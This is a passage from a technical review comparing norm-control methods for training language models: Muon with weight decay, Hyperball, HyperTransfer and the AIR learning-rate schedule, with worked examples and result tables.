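They then used the formula to match Muon with weight decay to Muon Hyperball at every step, and the reverse. Each matched run largely reproduced the other method's validation-loss curve. They show this only in plots and give no error figure, so the result is less precise than that of Liu and colleagues, but it supports the same conclusion.

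### HyperTransfer

For networks that are exactly scale-invariant, the equivalence can be proved. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, show how a Hyperball run can reproduce a Muon run that nobody has trained. The method keeps track of the norm s that the Muon weights would have had, and sets Hyperball's learning rate to

η_H = ηU / ((1 − ηλ)s)

Suppose both runs start at W = (3, 4) with the update (1, 0), η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. Muon moves to 0.95 × (3, 4) − (0.5, 0) = (2.35, 3.80), which has a norm of 4.47. Hyperball, with a learning rate of 0.5/(0.95 × 5) = 0.105, moves to (2.47, 4.00) and then rescales to (2.63, 4.25). The two results point in the same direction.

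Hyperball's weights now have a larger norm than Muon's, so their next gradient is smaller. The method also corrects for this, multiplying the gradient by 5/4.47 before adding it to the momentum. Otherwise the two optimizers would combine old and new gradients in different proportions.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues added normalization layers to a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to make its hidden matrices exactly scale-invariant. When tuned separately, Muon and Muon Hyperball reached losses of 3.213 and 3.210, and each could match the other's final loss to within about 0.0001.

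In an ordinary Transformer, no single factor converts the gradient at one weight norm into the gradient at another. An extended version of the method therefore computes the gradient with the weights rescaled to the other run's norm. The final losses matched to within 0.0004, but this was nearly guaranteed, because the network that produces the gradients then has the target run's norm as well as its step size. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant in ordinary networks. Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that, because their matched runs computed gradients at different norms.

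The most practical finding concerns how to compare optimizers fairly. On the ordinary GPT-2, trained on 3 billion tokens, the ranking depended on where the learning rate ended:

| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | Muon with decay | Muon Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for both | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| 0.1 for Muon, 0.047 for Hyperball | 3.238 | 3.221 |
| Zero for both | 3.217 | 3.212 |

Muon's weights grew during the run, so when its nominal learning rate had fallen to 0.1 of its peak, its measured effective rate had fallen to 0.047 of its peak on average. Giving Hyperball the same effective ratio turned its tie with Muon into a lead of 0.017 in loss. Letting both rates fall to zero reduced that lead to 0.005. These are single short runs, but changing the final learning rate alone moved Muon's loss by 0.021, more than many published gaps between norm-control methods.

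Two optimizers with the same nominal schedule can be mismatched in one direction in a short test and in the opposite direction in full-length training. This is because weights have time to shrink in a long run, which partly offsets the fall in the learning rate.

### Why norm-controlled runs start behind and finish ahead

Runs with weight decay or Hyperball pull ahead late in training. Liu and colleagues call this delayed acceleration and attribute it to the effective learning rate. A larger relative step makes faster progress but also adds more noise, which hides the progress until the learning rate falls.

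The loss x²/2 + 0.005y², with weights x and y, shows how this works. The gradient for x has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the gradient for y has none. The weight y starts at 2, and gradient descent runs for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.05.

| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from noise in x | 0.0263 | 0.0128 |
| Loss from slow progress in y | 0.0027 | 0.0074 |
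| Total | 0.0290 | 0.0202 |
| Total after the noise has faded | 0.0027 | 0.0074 |

The run with larger steps looks worse until the learning rate falls, although it has already made more lasting progress.

If this explanation is right, a run that starts lowering its learning rate too late may end before the advantage appears. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 135-million-parameter model with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The run with weight decay (λ = 0.1) still finished behind the run without it when the learning rate fell over only the last 10% of training, but finished ahead when it fell over the last 30%.

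They also tested whether the benefit comes from keeping the weights small. They made the weight norm match that of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training, then let it grow faster. The final loss was lower than with decay throughout, because the larger norm reduced the effective learning rate more quickly near the end. This fits Arefin and colleagues' finding that using decay early and then switching it off beat constant decay.

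Whether a fixed norm helps can depend on the learning-rate schedule. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 billion parameters, 110 million of them active, on 128 billion tokens. Under a cosine schedule, the run with fixed norms started behind the run with weight decay but overtook it. The fixed-norm run stayed behind throughout under a warmup-stable-decay schedule and finished with a substantially higher loss.

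During the long plateau of the second schedule, fixed norms hold the effective learning rate at its peak. With weight decay, the weights grow during the plateau, so the effective rate falls even though the nominal rate is constant. The cosine schedule lowers the rate in both runs, but with decay the growing weights make it fall too quickly at first. The advantage of a fixed norm disappears when only the schedule changes, which would be hard to explain if a fixed norm were beneficial in itself.

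Yu and colleagues also matched the fixed-norm run to the decay run in two ways. When they adjusted its learning rate, a gap of several thousandths in loss remained. When they instead kept the learning rate and imposed the norms recorded from the decay run, the gap fell below 0.0002. The second result is less informative because a run with the same learning rates and norms as the decay run is practically the same run.

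### A schedule designed for the effective learning rate

With fixed norms, the effective learning rate is proportional to the nominal one, so a developer can choose its schedule directly. Yu and colleagues derive one from a simple model. Let m be the cosine of the angle between a weight matrix and the best possible direction. One step changes m by about

aη − bη²m

The first term is progress, where *a* measures how strongly the sideways part of the update points towards the best direction. The second term is the progress lost by keeping the norm fixed. A sideways step increases the matrix's norm, and scaling the matrix back down also shrinks the part that was already well aligned.

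The learning rate that raises m the most is a/(2bm), so it should fall as the alignment improves. At that rate, m² grows by about a²/(2b) per step. If a and b are constant, m grows as √t and the best learning rate falls as 1/√t. Yu and colleagues prove that, in this model, choosing the best rate at each moment is also best for the whole run.

In the training runs, b varied by less than 1%, and a changed slowly enough to give nearly the same schedule. But these measurements are only a partial check, because nobody knows the best direction for a real weight matrix, so a had to be estimated from the current gradient.

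The pure 1/√t curve is also still at about a third of its peak when training ends. AIR, short for affine inverse-square-root decay, stretches the curve so that it reaches a chosen final value. If k is the number of steps since warmup and K is the length of the decay phase, then

q(k) = 1/√(1 + 8k/K)  
η(k) = η_min + (η_peak − η_min) × (q(k) − q(K)) / (1 − q(K))

Yu and colleagues compared AIR with a cosine schedule that had the same final learning rate and the same sum of learning rates over the run. AIR starts much higher, is lower in the middle and flattens out near the end:

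| Share of decay phase completed | Cosine (× 10⁻³) | AIR (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.07 | 1.95 |
| 12.5% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

They also trained a larger model with 35.7 billion parameters, 790 million of them active, on 500 billion tokens. The benchmark score is an average over eleven tests.

| Total parameters | Norm control and schedule | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Benchmark score |
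|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 billion | Decay, cosine | 1.753 | 2.205 | 28.03 |
| 4.7 billion | Fixed norms, cosine | 1.740 | 2.185 | 29.24 |
| 4.7 billion | Fixed norms, AIR | 1.730 | 2.174 | 29.97 |
| 35.7 billion | Decay, cosine | 1.423 | 1.857 | 53.73 |
| 35.7 billion | Fixed norms, cosine | 1.431 | 1.843 | 56.22 |
| 35.7 billion | Fixed norms, AIR | 1.421 | 1.832 | 57.78 |

Changing the schedule lowered both losses by about 0.01 at each size. The comparison with weight decay is less fair, at least for the smaller model, because the weight decay run used the peak learning rate that worked best for fixed norms with a cosine schedule.

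The square root doesn't seem to be essential. Schedules based on 1/t and 1/t², stretched in the same way, also reached a training loss of 1.730 on the smaller model. The best schedules share a steep early fall and a long, flat tail.

The later part of the schedule mattered most. Yu and colleagues compared AIR with a schedule that had the same peak, final value and sum but led to a final loss about 0.005 higher. Swapping the schedules from roughly the midpoint of training onward transferred about 90% of that difference between the runs, while swapping earlier parts changed little. This does not necessarily conflict with the idea that norm control gains its advantage early, because these two schedules had equal sums of learning rates, whereas decay and Hyperball can raise the total effective learning rate over a run.

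In MuonGS and Muown, growing weight norms slow the turning of the weights, which can produce a similar 1/√t fall in the effective learning rate without a schedule. This may explain part of their success.

AIR's gains also carried over to weights whose norms were not fixed. When Yu and colleagues imposed AIR's effective learning rates on a run with the norms of an earlier decay run, the training loss followed the fixed-norm AIR curve closely. Because they replayed recorded norms, this doesn't provide a ready-made schedule for ordinary weight decay. Yuan and colleagues give a formula that could. To turn a matrix by a chosen small angle e at each step, while its norm evolves freely, set

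η = e‖W‖ / (U + eλ‖W‖)

For e = 0.01, ‖W‖ = 100, U = 819 and λ = 0.1, the learning rate is 0.00122.

Lowering the learning rate faster early in training does not always help. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Xiao and colleagues used the schedule η₀(1 − (t/T)^0.4), which drops to 60% of its peak after a tenth of the run. Muon Hyperball reached the target loss in 3,150 steps with this schedule, compared with 3,175 for a slightly gentler one. In other experiments with more aggressive schedules, Hyperball was ahead early but later fell well behind Muon with weight decay.

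### Where matching weakens

The close agreement between matched runs depends on the model's normalization layers. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 124-million-parameter model after removing some of this normalization:

| Model | Average gap between matched runs |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.0023 |
| Without query–key normalization | 0.0052 |
| Without query–key normalization, and with fixed gains | 0.0184 |

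The last row is surprising, because fixing the gains makes the network more scale-invariant. A likely reason is that only trainable gains can compensate for a change in the size of the weights.

Rapid changes also weakened the match, which fits this explanation. When the learning rate and the norm rose and fell together by 50%, the average gap was 0.0028 with two cycles over the run and 0.0075 with 32. The difference in loss oscillated at the same frequency, which suggests that the rest of the network needs time to adjust. Liu and colleagues also suspect some kind of delayed compensation, but do not identify the mechanism.

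The step-size explanation is therefore less certain for models without query–key normalization. The large model Kimi K2 is one example, because its compressed keys rule out the usual normalization. With a gap of 0.005, step size would still explain most of a 0.02 gain, but the tests without this normalization used only small models.

### What one number per matrix leaves out

The effective learning rate is a single number for a whole matrix. That is enough to describe weight decay and Hyperball, which both rescale the whole matrix, but not methods that change the relative speed of different rows.

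If a matrix has two rows with norms 1 and 3, an update that moves each row by 0.03 at right angles to itself turns the first row by about 0.03 radians and the second by 0.01. If both rows had a norm of 2.24, the Frobenius norm would be the same, but each row would turn by 0.013 radians. The two matrices have the same effective learning rate, but in the first, one neuron's weights turn three times as fast as the other's. NorMuon, which rescales rows of the update, can change these relative speeds without changing the matrix's norm.

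Capping singular values raises a similar problem, because matching the effective learning rate corrects only for the change in the Frobenius norm. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 64 and one singular value of 10, with all the others below 2. Capping the largest at 2 lowers the Frobenius norm only to 63.2, so the effective learning rate rises by about 1%, but the most the matrix can stretch an input falls fivefold.

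A search found no matched tests of row or spectral control. This gap matters because much current work on norm control uses these constraints. Besides SSO, for example, *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) lists Mano, which uses the oblique manifold, the set of matrices whose rows or columns all have length one.

A fairly simple test for Muown would be to record how far each row turns at every step of a Muown run, then give each row of an ordinary Muon run its own learning rate to reproduce those angles. Lion and colleagues found leads for Muown over Muon that were several times the usual matching error, so the result should be clear. Any remaining lead would have to come from something other than turning speed, such as the trained row magnitudes. Spectral control would be harder to test because the singular directions change during training.

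The existing evidence is only suggestive. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, fixing row norms worked about as well as fixing the overall norm, but training the row magnitudes helped. A single effective learning rate doesn't capture the extra freedom that trainable row magnitudes provide.

### Stability, tuning and downstream quality

Two runs with the same loss curve can still differ in how easily they become unstable. Liu and colleagues matched an AdamW run with weight decay by training without decay and raising the learning rate to about 0.04 to compensate for the growing weights. When D'Angelo and colleagues tried a similar substitution in bf16, training diverged. Matching loss curves therefore show that decay can be replaced in principle, but they don't show that removing it is safe.

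Reproducing norm control through the learning rate is also awkward. When Yuan and colleagues converted a Hyperball schedule for use with Muon, each matrix needed its own peak learning rate, and all the schedules included a long warmup. With fixed norms, one shared schedule gives every matrix the intended relative step.

Norm control also makes some schedules easier to achieve. Glentis and colleagues note that earlier work on the effective learning rate doesn't examine how much of it a run can accumulate in total. Their runs without weight decay gained little from a higher nominal rate, so a developer who wants a much larger total would need to limit weight growth or keep raising the learning rate to offset it.

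Training loss can also be a poor guide to the quality of the finished model. In Yu and colleagues' larger model, fixed norms with a cosine schedule gave a training loss 0.008 higher than weight decay did, but an evaluation loss 0.014 lower and a benchmark average 2.5 points higher. The four matching studies report only losses for their matched runs, so we don't know whether those runs would also perform alike on downstream tasks or after fine-tuning.
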